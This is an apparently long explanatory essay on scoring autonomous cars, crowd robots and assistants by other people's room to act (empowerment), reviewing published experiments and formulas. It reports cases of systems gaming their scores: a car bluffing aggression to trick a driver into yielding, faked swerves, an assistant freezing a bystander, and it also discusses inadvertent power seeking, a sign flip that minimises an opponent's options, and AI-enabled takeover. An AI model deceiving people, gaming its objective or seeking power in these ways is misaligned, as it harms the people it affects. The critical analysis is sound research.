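### Crowding a driver to give her room

Suppose that before merging, the car drifts over the line in front of her and slows a little until she drops back 5 metres. It then matches her speed and merges. She is now 17 metres behind it, so she can close up by 9 metres and still keep her gap of 8, which restores her full 18 metres of room. If the car's score depends on her room after the merge, it gets 4.17 bits this way and 3.70 by simply merging. The car has steered her, because it drifted over the line to make her fall back. Any machine scored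 this way can gain by moving people to where they have more options.

A designer could instead score the car on the sum of her room at every moment, including while the car is crowding her, or on the positions she has lost compared with a world without the car. The table compares four plans under the simplifying assumption that crowding takes three seconds and leaves her only 4 metres of room, as braking did. In the third plan, the car fakes a swerve, and she falls back although nothing is in her way.

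| Plan | Her room, first 3 s | Her room after the merge | Positions lost, first 3 s | Positions lost after the merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge at once, 12 m ahead | 13 m | 13 m | 5 m | 5 m |
| Crowd her back 5 m, then merge | 4 m | 18 m | 14 m | 5 m |
| Fake a swerve so that she drops back 5 m, then merge | 18 m | 18 m | 0 m | 5 m |
| Wait 3 s, then merge 12 m ahead | 18 m | 13 m | 0 m | 5 m |

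When every moment is scored, crowding the other driver lowers the car's score by 1.70 bits in the first three seconds, then raises it by 0.47 bits in every three seconds that follow. Crowding therefore raises the total if the car expects to stay in front of her for 12 seconds or more, which is a short time on a motorway. She might drop back by herself soon after an ordinary merge, in which case crowding gains nothing. But scoring every moment does not penalise a faked swerve, because she could have carried on and so keeps the full 18 metres throughout. The car would score higher by deceiving her in this way than by crowding her. It would score just as well by indicating and letting her decide to make space, so the score does not distinguish an honest signal from a deceptive one.

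Both gains disappear when her reachable positions are compared with those she would have had without the car. After the crowding, she can reach anywhere from 14 metres behind the point where her old steady speed would have taken her to 4 metres ahead of it. Without the car, she could have reached anywhere from 9 metres behind that point to 9 metres ahead. She has lost the same 5 metres ahead as after an ordinary merge, and the extra room behind her doesn't make up for them. The faked swerve also scores no better than an honest wait.

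For this to work, the baseline has to record which positions she could have reached, because the car could otherwise match a baseline of 18 metres by giving her a different 18 metres. It also has to start from the course she was on before the car interfered. If the car recalculates the baseline from wherever she is now, crowding her counts as a loss of 14 metres once and nothing afterwards, while merging immediately counts as a loss of 5 metres in every three seconds, so crowding scores better within six seconds of the merge. But a baseline that never resets becomes unreliable, since nobody can say where she would have been ten minutes later. It also requires the car to predict what she would have done on her own, such as slowing down for a lorry, which brings back part of the human model that a simple count of her room avoids.

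### Charging a car for inconvenience

The comparison with a world without the car appears in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, but it applies there to a driver's costs instead of her room. The car still predicts how she will respond to each plan, as in Sadigh's method, and then pays for the trouble the plan causes her:

$$C_R = C_{\text{self}} + \lambda_c \max\{0,\; C_H - C_H^{\text{alt}}\}$$

A cost here is a reward with its sign reversed, so the car tries to minimize it. $C_{\text{self}}$ covers the car's own safety, speed, comfort and progress. $C_H$ is the driver's cost under the plan, $C_H^{\text{alt}}$ is the lowest cost she could have had in some alternative situation, and $\lambda_c$ is the weight on courtesy. Because of the maximum, the courtesy term raises the car's cost when the plan leaves her worse off than in the alternative, but does not lower it when the plan leaves her better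 off. The researchers base this on evidence that people care more about losses than about gains. They also note that a car that counted all her costs, including those it had not caused, might be too cautious.

They consider three alternatives, in which the car is absent, does whatever suits her best, or carries on as it was. In their simulated lane changes, all three give the same result, because she would have driven on at a steady speed. As the researchers raised the weight on courtesy, the car left a larger gap in front of her and she braked less. When she started slightly faster, the courteous car merged behind her. In a left turn across her path, the car without the courtesy term went immediately and forced her to brake, while the courteous one waited until she had passed.

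The alternatives lead to different behaviour when the human driver wants to turn right into the path of a car coming from her left. If the car were absent or entirely helpful, she could turn straight away, so a courteous car judged against that alternative slows down and lets her out. If the car had carried on as before, she would have had to wait anyway, so a car judged against that alternative incurs no penalty for keeping its speed and going first.

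The last of these baselines is easy to exploit. Suppose her cost is the square of the speed she loses, and the car in front of her is already slowing, so that she will lose 3 metres per second if it continues. Her baseline cost is then 9, so a plan that makes her lose exactly 3 metres per second counts as causing no inconvenience. If the baseline were instead a road without the car, the same plan would incur a penalty of 9. All three baselines also start from wherever she is now, because the planner recalculates them at every step and looks only ten steps of 0.1 seconds ahead. A car that pushes her back is therefore penalised only while it is pushing.

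Measures of courtesy and of room can also give different results for an ordinary merge. If the driver behind only wants to hold her speed, a car that merges 12 metres ahead at that speed takes 5 metres of her room but causes her little or no inconvenience. If she was about to accelerate, the same merge does inconvenience her. Courtesy fits her wishes better, but the car has to know them, and the researchers assume it knows her cost function.

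A high weight on courtesy even led an automated car to steer other drivers more. In one simulation, an obstacle blocked the car's lane, so it had to use an oncoming driver's lane to get past. With the helpful baseline, the car waited for her, but it also backed up to stop the vehicle behind it from pulling out in front of her. Its objective included courtesy only to her, so it blocked the other vehicle to spare her the inconvenience.

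The researchers also tested whether people drive this way. They took 153 recorded lane changes from a California motorway, used 100 to learn a cost function with and without the courtesy term, and compared the results with the other 53. The version with courtesy came closer to what the drivers had done and left more space for the driver behind. This is decent evidence that drivers give some weight to the trouble they cause others. They add that a good model of human driving isn't necessarily a good aim for a car.

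### A graceful way to force someone to yield

Ren, Elliott and colleagues (2019), in *How Shall I Drive?*, penalise a car for departing from what the other driver would like it to do:

$$\min_{\xi_M}\; \mathbb{E}\big[f(\xi_M,\xi_H)\big] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \xi_M^{\text{wanted}} - \xi_M\rVert^2\big]$$

Here $\xi_M$ is the car's planned motion and $\xi_H$ is the other driver's. The function $f$ covers the risk of a collision and the car's failure to get across, and $\xi_M^{\text{wanted}}$ is the motion the car believes the other driver would prefer from it. The weight $\beta$ sets how much this "gracefulness" matters.

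Ren and colleagues tested it on a simulated crossing where two software-controlled vehicles approach at right angles. When each vehicle only predicted the other's behaviour and adapted to it, both hesitated indefinitely. When the automated car took account of how the other driver would respond to it, it bluffed by behaving aggressively, although it was in fact cautious. The other driver believed it was aggressive and gave way. Ren and colleagues write that the car "successfully tricks" the driver. This is manipulation in the strict sense, because it works through a false belief.

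With a low weight on gracefulness, the car still forced the other driver to yield, but did so more gently by reaching the crossing slightly earlier. The table shows the effect of raising the weight when the other driver was cautious.

| Weight on gracefulness, β | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Departure from what the driver wanted (lower is better) | 39.4 | 31.2 | 14.8 | 11.2 | 5.0 | 2.2 |
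| Time until the two agreed who would go | 43 | 44 | 45 | 49 | 57 | 20 |
| Who went first | Automated car | Automated car | Other driver | Other driver | Other driver | Other driver |

Without the gracefulness term, the departure was 58.3. At a weight of 0.10 it was nearly half that, but the other driver still gave way, so a better gracefulness score didn't mean the car had stopped steering the driver. Ren and colleagues present these "passive-aggressive" motions as more sophisticated behaviour. The car let the other driver go first only at weights of 0.15 and above, and settling who went first then took longer, except at weights high enough to make the car's intentions obvious.

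The definition of the wanted motion creates its own incentive to manipulate the other driver. Ren and colleagues derive that motion from the outcomes that would be stable given what the other driver believes about the car. In one of their examples, if a cautious driver thinks the car is aggressive, the only stable outcome is for the car to go at full speed while the driver stops. The wanted motion is then to go, so going carries no gracefulness penalty. If the driver thinks the car is cautious, the wanted motion is to stop, and going at full speed carries a penalty of $25\beta$ points. The planner in the paper takes the driver's current beliefs as given, so it doesn't try to change them to avoid the penalty. A car that learned to maximise the same score over a whole encounter would have an incentive to look aggressive.

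### Robots that walk among people

The closest match to an objective based on room comes from robots in crowds. The robot built by van der Heiden, Mirus and van Hoof (2020), in *Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, earns a reward for the empowerment of the pedestrians around it:

$$R = (1-\beta)\,\hat I + \beta R_e$$

$R_e$ rewards the robot for reaching its destination and penalises it for colliding with people or getting too close. $\hat I$ is an estimate of the pedestrians' empowerment one step ahead, and $\beta$ was 0.25. Three neural networks produce the estimate. The first generates ways a pedestrian might move, the second predicts what would follow, and the third infers from the result which movement she made. The third network is more accurate when her movements have more effect on what happens.

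The researchers trained the robot among five simulated people and tested it in 500 scenes. They compared it with SARL, an earlier robot that also learned by trial and error but had no reward for empowerment, and with a robot that the simulated people could not see.

| Robot | Robot's travel time | People's travel time | Jerkiness of the robot's motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for people's empowerment | 10.9 | 9.1 | 0.51 |
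| SARL | 10.6 | 10.7 | 0.77 |
| Invisible to people | 11.5 | 9.1 | 0.73 |

SARL had learned to save time by relying on people to get out of its way. The robot with the empowerment reward took 0.3 seconds longer than SARL, but people finished 1.6 seconds sooner than they did with SARL, as quickly as if they had not seen a robot. In one scene, the robot with the empowerment reward stopped to let people pass, and all five had reached their goals by the time it reached its own. SARL arrived earlier, when only two people had reached theirs. Thirty people each steered one of the pedestrians in a simulator and rated the robot's social behaviour from 1 to 10. The robot with the empowerment reward received the highest ratings, and the differences between the three robots were statistically significant ($p < 0.01$).

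Van der Heiden and colleagues' results are the best evidence so far that scoring people's options can shift the work of avoiding collisions from people to a machine. Their weak point is that they represent a pedestrian's state as a map, centred on her, of who is nearby and how they are moving. If this is taken literally, a pedestrian with nobody near her has an empty map whichever way she walks, so she has no empowerment, while a robot beside her would let her actions change the map. A robot that learned this would stay close to people. Theirs kept about the same distance from people as SARL did, so it doesn't seem to have learned this, but a designer who used a similar map for cars would have to check that the cars hadn't either.

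*In Search of a Lost Metric* (Baddam, Chalaki and colleagues, 2025) proposes human empowerment as a measure of socially conscious navigation. A robot has no opportunity to exploit a measure that designers use only to judge finished runs, unless they then select the robots that score best.

Another approach is to measure who moves out of the way. *Responsibility and Engagement* (2025) divides up the credit for avoiding collisions in simulations where a robot crosses a 10 by 10 metre area among 20 people. When the robot reacted only to imminent collisions, people typically did about 64% of the evading and the robot about 3%. When it followed the same rules as the simulated people, its share rose to about 33%. A score like this would detect the car that crowds the woman in the left lane, because she is the one who falls back. Unlike her room to manoeuvre, though, it wouldn't show whether she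 had any choice.

### Cars that keep their own options open

*Decentralized Traffic Flow Optimization Through Intrinsic Motivation* (Papala, Polani and Tiomkin, 2024) studies cars that each maximise their own empowerment. It uses a standard traffic model, a single-lane road divided into cells. At each step, every car speeds up by one unit if it can, slows down if it would hit the car in front, brakes at random with a fixed probability, and moves. The random braking is enough to cause traffic jams.

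The researchers replaced some of the cars with ones that pick whichever speed $a$ leads to the most empowerment on average:

$$\langle\mathcal{E}\rangle(a) = \sum_{s'} p(s'\mid s,a)\,\mathcal{E}^n(s')$$

Here $\mathcal{E}^n(s')$ is the car's empowerment over the next $n$ steps ($n \le 3$) if it arrives in state $s'$. The car observes only the distance to the vehicle ahead and that vehicle's speed. It has more options behind a distant or fast vehicle than close behind a slow one, so it tends to leave itself room to manoeuvre. Traffic flow improved by up to about 27% when ordinary cars braked at random a fifth of the time, and by up to about 58% when they did so half the time. Cars' average time at a standstill fell by up to about 85%.

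Part of this gain probably has little to do with empowerment. The empowered cars didn't brake at random, and Papala and colleagues credit much of the improvement to these cars not braking when they are moving slowly or standing still. They compared the empowered cars only with traffic in which every car braked at random, not with cars that followed the ordinary rules without the random braking. The empowered cars also slightly reduced the flow in light traffic and stopped helping in very dense traffic.

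The objective didn't include the drivers behind, but they still benefited because the slack smoothed out the jams. Other drivers may not benefit when there is a second lane. A car that cuts in front of the woman and matches her speed has clear road ahead, and leaving her less room doesn't lower its score. Van der Heiden and colleagues make the general point that an agent seeking its own empowerment tends to push others away.

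### Cars that weigh other people's rewards

An altruistic car takes other drivers' rewards into account directly. The usual formula comes from social psychology, where researchers describe how much a person cares about others by an angle $\varphi$, called *social value orientation*:

$$R = r_{\text{self}}\cos\varphi + r_{\text{others}}\sin\varphi$$

At 0° the car's reward counts only its own outcome, at 90° only other drivers' outcomes, and at 45° both equally. This formula doesn't discourage steering other drivers. Suppose a car at 45° can slow down in front of one driver to let another merge. The car loses 1 point, the driver behind it loses 2 and the merging driver gains 5. The car's reward is $0.71\times(-1) + 0.71\times(5-2) \approx 1.4$, so it slows the driver behind. The better it can predict how people will react, the more good it can do by steering them.

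Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021), in *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving*, trained cars on a version of this reward and wrote approvingly that the cars "guide the behavior" of human drivers. In their simulation, four automated cars share a motorway with human-driven ones, and another vehicle has to merge before its ramp ends. Most of the automated cars learned to speed up, while one slowed down and moved left to open a gap, which also slowed the vehicles behind it. When all four behaved altruistically, 12.2% of merges failed, compared with 74.4% when only one did. The researchers had set up the problem so that no car could solve it alone, so a high failure rate with one altruistic car was almost guaranteed. The distances travelled are more informative. On average, both the automated and the human-driven cars went farther than when the automated cars were selfish.

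The cars had no explicit model of how people drive and learned what to expect by trial and error. The human drivers were simulated with fairly simple rules for following other cars and changing lanes, which Toghi and colleagues call conservative. The steering here was useful and mostly consisted of making space. But the reward would equally favour boxing a driver in if enough others gained, whereas a score based on each driver's room to manoeuvre would at least reflect that driver's loss.

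Sometimes a designer builds the steering incentive into the part of the reward that is supposed to represent other drivers. Poots (2024), in *RACE-SM*, trained a car to join a motorway from a ramp and calculated the benefit to the vehicles around it as

$$U_{\text{others}} = w_3 G_0 - w_4 G_c + w_5\min(V_{\text{car}} - V_{\text{behind}},\, 0)$$

$G_0$ is the size of the gap the car has chosen, $G_c$ is its distance from the middle of that gap, and the last term penalises the car for being slower than the vehicle behind. Suppose the car is travelling at 24 metres per second and the driver behind at 26. With Poots's weight of 8/13, the last term is −1.23. If the driver slows to 24, it rises to 0. By this formula, she is better off once the car has made her slow down. The reward is also zero until the car reaches the merging zone, so it never penalises anything the car does before then, though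 a car still on a ramp has few ways to affect motorway traffic.

Poots tested the car in 100 merges at each of three angles:

| Angle φ | Collisions | Merges with hard braking | Merges far from the middle of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (selfish) | 1 | 9 | 19 |
| 45° | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| 90° (altruistic) | 0 | 7 | 36 |

The car that weighed both sides equally did best. The purely altruistic car neglected its own position behind the vehicle ahead, and the car itself braked hard in four of the seven merges that involved hard braking. But these tests can't show whether the car slowed other drivers down. If a driver eased off early and gently, the tests would record no hard braking and a longer time to a possible collision, which Poots counts as a good sign.

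### Planners that already calculate room

Engineers know how to compute the set that a room-based objective needs. *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) defines a vehicle's *forward reachable set* as all the states it can reach within a given time using its available controls. The planner uses these sets to keep the automated car out of the space that other vehicles occupy. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) describes planning around road users the car can't see. The car plans for both the most likely outcomes and a cautious set of outcomes, so that it always has a fallback. Both planners use their sets to prevent collisions, and neither values a driver's room to manoeuvre for its own sake.

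A strict enough safety rule would also preserve the woman's room to manoeuvre. If the car had to keep 8 metres clear of every position she could reach within her 18 metres, it could not merge less than 17 metres in front of her, and she would keep all her options. This is close to the defensive driving that Sadigh and colleagues wanted to move beyond, since a car with such a rule might never find a gap in heavy traffic. The car could also still crowd her, because the rule applies to wherever she is now, and the car could satisfy it by pushing her back 5 metres first.

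There may be no published experiment that trains a car on the empowerment of the drivers around it, although the crowd robot suggests a way to begin. The experiment would have to estimate where each driver would have been without the car. If it measured only how much room drivers had after each merge, a car that forced them to leave a large gap would look more considerate than one that merged into a small gap without disturbing anyone.

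## Whose options should count when several people are affected?

A car that slows to let one driver in takes room from the driver behind it. Such conflicts arise wherever people share space or equipment, and they get worse when an assistant works for only one person. Suppose an office has four free meeting rooms and a manager needs one. An assistant that infers her goal books one room, but one that maximises her options books all four in case somebody else takes the one she turns out to want. She can then use any of the four rooms or none, which gives her $\log_2 5 = 2.32$ bits of empowerment. Her colleague, who had the same choice before the booking, now has 0 bits.

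The colleague is a *bystander*, a person whom an assistant affects without working for them. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, use a similar scheduling assistant as an example, and they propose a way to measure what bystanders lose. (The first version of their paper had the title *When Empowerment Disempowers*.)

### What a bystander loses

The measure compares two assistants in the same surroundings:

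$$D_B = J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - J_B(\pi_A)$$

$\pi_A$ is the trained assistant's policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference assistant's policy. $J_B$ is the sum, over all moments in an episode, of the bystander's effective empowerment over the next few steps, with later moments counting slightly less. If the colleague's total for the morning is 20 bits with the reference assistant and 14 with the trained one, $D_B$ is $20 - 14 = 6$ bits. The trained assistant disempowers the bystander whenever $D_B$ is above zero.

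Yang and colleagues argue that effective empowerment captures losses that a measure of reachable states would miss. Suppose a guide robot pushes a visitor in a wheelchair round ten museum rooms in a fixed order. She reaches every room, but nothing she does changes where she will be in five minutes, so her effective empowerment is zero.

They also prove a theorem about trade-offs, which are actions that raise the user's long-run empowerment and lower a bystander's, compared with what the reference assistant would do at that point. If the trained assistant makes trade-offs more often than the reference does, and the bystander loses more from the extra trade-offs than she gains from its other behaviour, then it disempowers her. For example, if each trade-off lowers her empowerment by at least half a bit and the assistant makes four extra ones, she loses at least 2 bits. If she gains no more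 than 1.5 bits from its other behaviour, she ends up at least half a bit worse off.

This describes the gains and losses more than it predicts them, since nobody can know them without running the assistant. But it correctly traces harm to a bystander to the assistant's behavior, since even a building full of narrow doorways does the bystander little harm if the assistant seldom stands in them.

### Four kinds of assistant on a small grid

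To see how often the problem arises, Yang and colleagues built Disempower-Grid, a collection of simulated worlds. Each is a five-by-five grid with walls, movable boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each plan a route to a goal, earn a point for reaching it, then get a new goal in a random place. A program generates the layouts and always starts the user where boxes could trap her, so that the assistant has something to help with.

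The researchers gave the assistant four sets of abilities and generated 100 layouts for each. For every layout they trained one assistant to maximise the user's empowerment and another to help the user reach her goal. They call the second objective goal inference, but their appendix lists the user's goal among this assistant's observations, so it may not have had to infer the goal. Neither objective included the bystander. The baseline was an assistant that acted at random. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander was disempowered.

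| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Helps with the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The choice of objective made no significant difference in the first two rows and a very large one in the last two. The layouts were the same for both objectives, so the difference comes from what the assistants learned to do.

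Giving an assistant more abilities sometimes reduced harm. When the empowerment assistant could move any box instead of only the ones beside it, the rate fell from 56% to 31%. Yang and colleagues suspect that an assistant with more ways of helping the user is less likely to choose one that harms the bystander. But the assistant that helped with the user's goal did more harm when it could freeze people. It froze the bystander whenever she tried to move near the user, apparently because her movements got in the way.

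In one of the layouts with the largest losses, the empowerment assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and stood on the goal for the rest of the round. In another, an assistant arranged boxes into a narrow gap and waited in it until the user came that way. In a third, the bystander began the round boxed into a corner where the user's goal never appeared, and the assistant left her there.

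Whether the third case counts as disempowerment depends on the reference. An absent assistant would also have left the bystander in the corner. A random assistant that can move any box will sometimes free her by accident, so the trained one counts as disempowering her by comparison. The random reference could also make an assistant look better than it is, because a random assistant will presumably freeze the bystander now and then, and one that never does so will compare well. This may account for part of the low 27%.

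The percentages also need some caution because the paper's definition counts any fall, however small. If the researchers counted that way, an assistant with no systematic effect on the bystander would show a fall in roughly half the layouts by chance, so the rates between 43% and 61% are hard to interpret. The 96% rate is clear evidence of harm. The 27% and 31% rates suggest that an assistant maximising one person's empowerment often leaves a bystander no worse off than a random assistant would.

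The method of estimating empowerment also limits what the grid experiment can show. The program tries each possible first move and then has everyone, including the assistant, move at random for two more steps. The estimate therefore reflects where the boxes and people are, but not how the trained assistant would respond to the bystander. The simulated bystander never changes her behaviour, so she can't complain or learn to go another way.

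One remedy is to add the bystander's empowerment to the objective, as van der Heiden and others had proposed for cooperating agents. Yang and colleagues tried this on 110 further layouts, in which people had to fetch a key before entering the goal. An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. Maximising the sum of the two people's empowerment raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander reached her goals more often, but the user reached hers less often.

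### Adding up people's power

In a simple sum, a bit is worth the same whoever gets it. An assistant can then take a bit from someone who has only one and give it to someone who has ten, and its score stays the same. Heitzig and Potham propose a different way of combining people. They start from each person's goal-attainment power $I_h$, which depends on how many possible goals she can attain and how reliably, and define the power of the whole group as

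$$P = -\log_2 \sum_{h} 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

The sum runs over everyone, and $\xi$ sets how much inequality matters. Each person adds a term that shrinks as she becomes more powerful, so the least powerful people add the largest terms. With $\xi = 1$, two people with 3 bits and 1 bit give $2^{-3} + 2^{-1} = 0.625$, and $P = -\log_2 0.625 = 0.68$. The table shows what happens when one of them gains one bit.

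| Powers of the two people | Sum of their bits | P with ξ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 4 | 0.68 |
| 4 and 1 | 5 | 0.83 |
| 3 and 2 | 5 | 1.42 |

The extra bit raises the score by 0.15 if it goes to the stronger person and by 0.74 if it goes to the weaker one. If a machine takes one option from a person who has 20, it would have to make up for the loss by giving two more options to another person who has 20, or five more to a person who has 40.

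Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from conditions that they think any measure of a group's power should meet. The first few require that $P$ depend only on how much power each individual has, not on who they are, and that it rise whenever anyone's power rises. If someone's power is the same in two situations, that person must also not affect which one ranks higher. Together with a condition about newcomers, these imply that $P$ must be built from a sum in which the same function is applied to each person's power.

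Next, slowing everybody down equally must not change which of two situations is better. It multiplies everyone's chances of success by the same factor, which subtracts the same number of bits from each person. Only three kinds of function pass this test: a straight line, an exponential that keeps growing, and an exponential that levels off.

Heitzig and Potham then require that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one raise $P$, as long as the stronger one stays at least as strong as the other. This eliminates the growing exponential and also the straight line, which is the simple sum that Yang and colleagues tried, because a transfer leaves a sum unchanged. They could instead have required that no gain to one person can make up for some losses to an equally powerful person, which only a function that levels off satisfies. The condition about newcomers is that adding an all-powerful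 person changes nothing, which makes the function level off at zero. Finally, when there is only one person, her power in independent parts of her life must add up, which produces the logarithm at the front.

They describe the resulting aversion to inequality as rather strong, and defend it with the idea that everyone has some minimal rights. They prove that if $k \le 2^{\xi} - 1$, no gain to $k$ other people who also have 1 bit can justify taking somebody's last bit, which would leave her with one option instead of two. For a given $\xi$, this protection weakens as the group grows. With $\xi = 1$, no gain to one other person can justify taking her last bit, but with two others, the machine scores higher by taking it if each of them goes from 1 bit to slightly more than 2. In a town with a million others, a gain of about 0.0000014 bits each would be enough. Protecting her against all of them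 takes a $\xi$ of about 20, and the score then depends almost entirely on whoever is worst off.

### Power over time

The robot's long-term score applies a similar formula to future moments:

$$L(s_t) = -\log_2 \mathbb{E}\left[\Big(\sum_{u \ge t} \gamma_r^{\,u-t}\, 2^{-\eta P(s_u)}\Big)^{\rho}\right]$$

The sum runs over the present moment $t$ and all later moments $u$. The factor $\gamma_r$ gives later moments less weight, $\eta$ sets how much the robot avoids uneven power over time, and $\rho$ sets how much it avoids uncertainty. With only two moments, $\eta = \rho = 1$ and $\gamma_r = 0.9$, $L$ is 1.07 if $P$ is 2 at both moments, but only 0.06 if $P$ is 4 at first and 0 afterwards. Likewise, an even chance of a good or a bad future is worth less than a certain future in between.

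The formula combines people first and moments second, so it gives the same score whether two people take turns having more power or one of them always has more. If one person has 3 bits and another has 1, $P$ is 0.68 whether or not they swap places every day. Heitzig and Potham also describe the opposite order, which combines each person's power over her lifetime and then combines people. With two days, $\xi = 2$, $\eta$ and $\rho$ equal to 1 and no discounting, that version scores 0.36 if the two people swap places and −0.09 if they don't. Heitzig and Potham preferred the first order for practical reasons, such as being able to compare one generation's power with the next's. The second order seems closer to what most people sharing a car would call fair.

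### How a machine would treat a group

Heitzig and Potham work out what a machine with this objective would do in a few simple situations, such as splitting a resource between two people. Suppose the machine has four coins to give out, and each coin buys its owner one more independent yes-or-no choice, worth 1 bit. With $\xi = 1$, giving each person two coins gives $P = 1$, a split of three and one gives 0.68, and giving everything to one person gives −0.09, so the machine splits the coins equally.

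The result changes if a small share is useless. Suppose a car costs four coins, two coins buy nothing, and owning the car is worth 4 bits. Splitting the coins equally leaves both people with 0 bits and gives $P = -1$, while buying the car for one of them gives $P = -0.09$. The machine therefore buys the car, though in practice it might look for a way for them to share it.

They expect the machine to be more reluctant to give someone the means to hurt other people than the means to hurt herself, because a weapon that gives one person power over another creates inequality. They also expect it to follow social norms, such as queuing, because people expect others to follow these norms when they make plans, and a machine that jumped the queue would upset those plans.

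A less welcome effect is "inadvertent power seeking". A machine that does research and shares its findings might understand some that no person can, and it would then gain more power than the people it was trying to help. $P$ would not discourage this, because the sum includes people but not the machine.

Heitzig and Potham made most of these predictions without formal analysis, and nobody seems to have tested the group formula. The only experiment, in their 2025 paper, had one simulated person in a small grid, so the robot never had to weigh one person's options against another's. They say the approach needs independent attempts to break it and trials with real people.

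They also leave open how people affect each other's power, and what groups can do together. Suppose a million and one people vote on a yes-or-no question and every voter is equally likely to go either way. One voter's ballot decides the result about once in 1,250 such votes, so she gets the result she wants 50.04% of the time, compared with 50% if a machine tossed a coin. With the exponent $\zeta = 2$, her vote adds about 0.0023 bits to her power. A machine maximising $P$ would replace the referendum with a coin toss if that let it give every voter slightly more than 0.0023 bits elsewhere in her life. Heitzig and Potham mention in a footnote that a designer could define power for groups as well as individuals, which might prevent this, but they don't develop the idea.

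### Who is on the list

Whoever builds the assistant has to list the people whose power it counts. Heitzig and Potham's condition that people's names don't matter guarantees equal treatment only to those already on the list. They acknowledge that deciding who counts as human could become an issue on a large scale.

Each person on the list adds a positive term to the sum in their formula, so $P$ falls whenever someone with limited power joins. Two people with 3 bits and 1 bit give 0.68, and removing the weaker one raises $P$ to 3. A machine that predicted updates to the list would therefore give a higher score to outcomes in which the weaker person died or moved away. Dividing the sum by the number of people would reduce the problem, but it would break the condition that adding an all-powerful person leaves $P$ unchanged.

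Time has the same effect, because every further moment adds another term. With $\gamma_r = 0.9$ and $\eta$ and $\rho$ equal to 1, a world that stays at $P = 2$ for ever has a long-term score of −1.32, while one that ends after a single moment at $P = 2$ scores 2. A designer can avoid both results by keeping everyone on the list for good and treating the end of the world as a state that continues for ever. Heitzig and Potham do something like this when they model the robot's destruction. But then somebody has to decide whether the list includes people who haven't been born yet. Heitzig and Potham mention population ethics, the branch of philosophy that deals with such questions, as a likely source of trouble.

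The level of detail in the list of goals also matters, because splitting one of a person's goals into two raises her measured power. The formula gives more weight to gains by people with less measured power. If the split takes her from three goals she is certain to achieve to four, then with $\xi = 1$ her next small gain counts only three quarters as much as the same gain to a neighbour who still has three. The machine would therefore tend to help the people whose goals its designers had described in least detail.

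A company selling assistants will probably count only its customer's options. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues write that their method could easily be adapted to serve one chosen person, and they urge care because power is already unequally distributed. They also warn that changing a single sign would make the method minimise someone's empowerment, and that people might use such a tool to handicap their political opponents.

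Empowerment is useful for helping strangers because a machine can increase it without knowing their goals, but this would also make it useful against them. To obstruct someone by reversing goal inference, a machine would have to know what she wanted, which an opponent has every reason to hide. A machine that minimises her empowerment would not need to know this, because it reduces her influence over what happens, whatever she is trying to do. Reversing Heitzig and Potham's formula would be particularly cruel, because the machine would start with the weaker person. If two people have powers of 3 bits and 1 bit, taking a bit from the stronger lowers $P$ by 0.26, while taking one from the weaker lowers it by 0.85.

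Assistants can do harm even if nobody reverses the sign of their objective. If a small group's assistants maximise only that group's power, and the group competes with everyone else for the same things, the others lose. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, lists a group using AI systems to seize power for itself among the ways AI might disempower people. Measuring $D_B$ for people outside the group would help an auditor notice this, if the auditor rather than the group chose the reference assistant.

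### Helping one person without taking from the rest

An assistant that must never reduce anybody's options could hardly do anything. For example, booking a room for the manager reduces her colleague's options from five to four, or from 2.32 bits to 2, so this rule would forbid it.

Heitzig and Potham suggest a looser rule, under which an assistant serves one person and the group's power only limits what it may do. It may take any action that leaves the group's expected future at least as good as one in which $P$ stays at its present level forever. This allows one person's gain to offset another's loss, but it is still very strict. Suppose booking the room leaves the manager with her 2.32 bits. With $\xi = 1$, $P$ falls from 1.32 to 1.15 during the meeting and then returns to 1.32. The rule forbids the booking unless the meeting later increases people's power enough to make up for the dip.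 Heitzig and Potham warn that a similar constraint, that long-term power must never fall, might be impossible to satisfy. A designer could allow small temporary losses, but would have to choose a limit for them.

The assistant could also give the bystander's empowerment a weight between zero and one. Yang and colleagues used equal weights in their trial, and note that there is no correct answer about whom to favour. They add that the assistant needs to know what each bystander is able to do, which may be unrealistic when there are many of them. An assistant that assumed everyone could climb stairs would treat blocking a lift as harmless. Their trial suggests that such a compromise can still be useful. In the one layout they show in detail, the assistant with equal weights helped the user less than one devoted to her, but both people did better than with an assistant that acted at random.

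Equal weights would give the manager and her colleague two rooms each, and so would Heitzig and Potham's formula with $\xi = 1$. But the manager needs only one room. If her colleague is running a workshop that needs three, the even split leaves the workshop one room short and the manager with a spare. An assistant that asked them both could have given each what they needed. Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise in which the machine starts out ignorant of people's goals and gives more weight to the likelier ones as it learns. In the office, the machine would then move towards giving the colleague three rooms, as long as it was right about the workshop.
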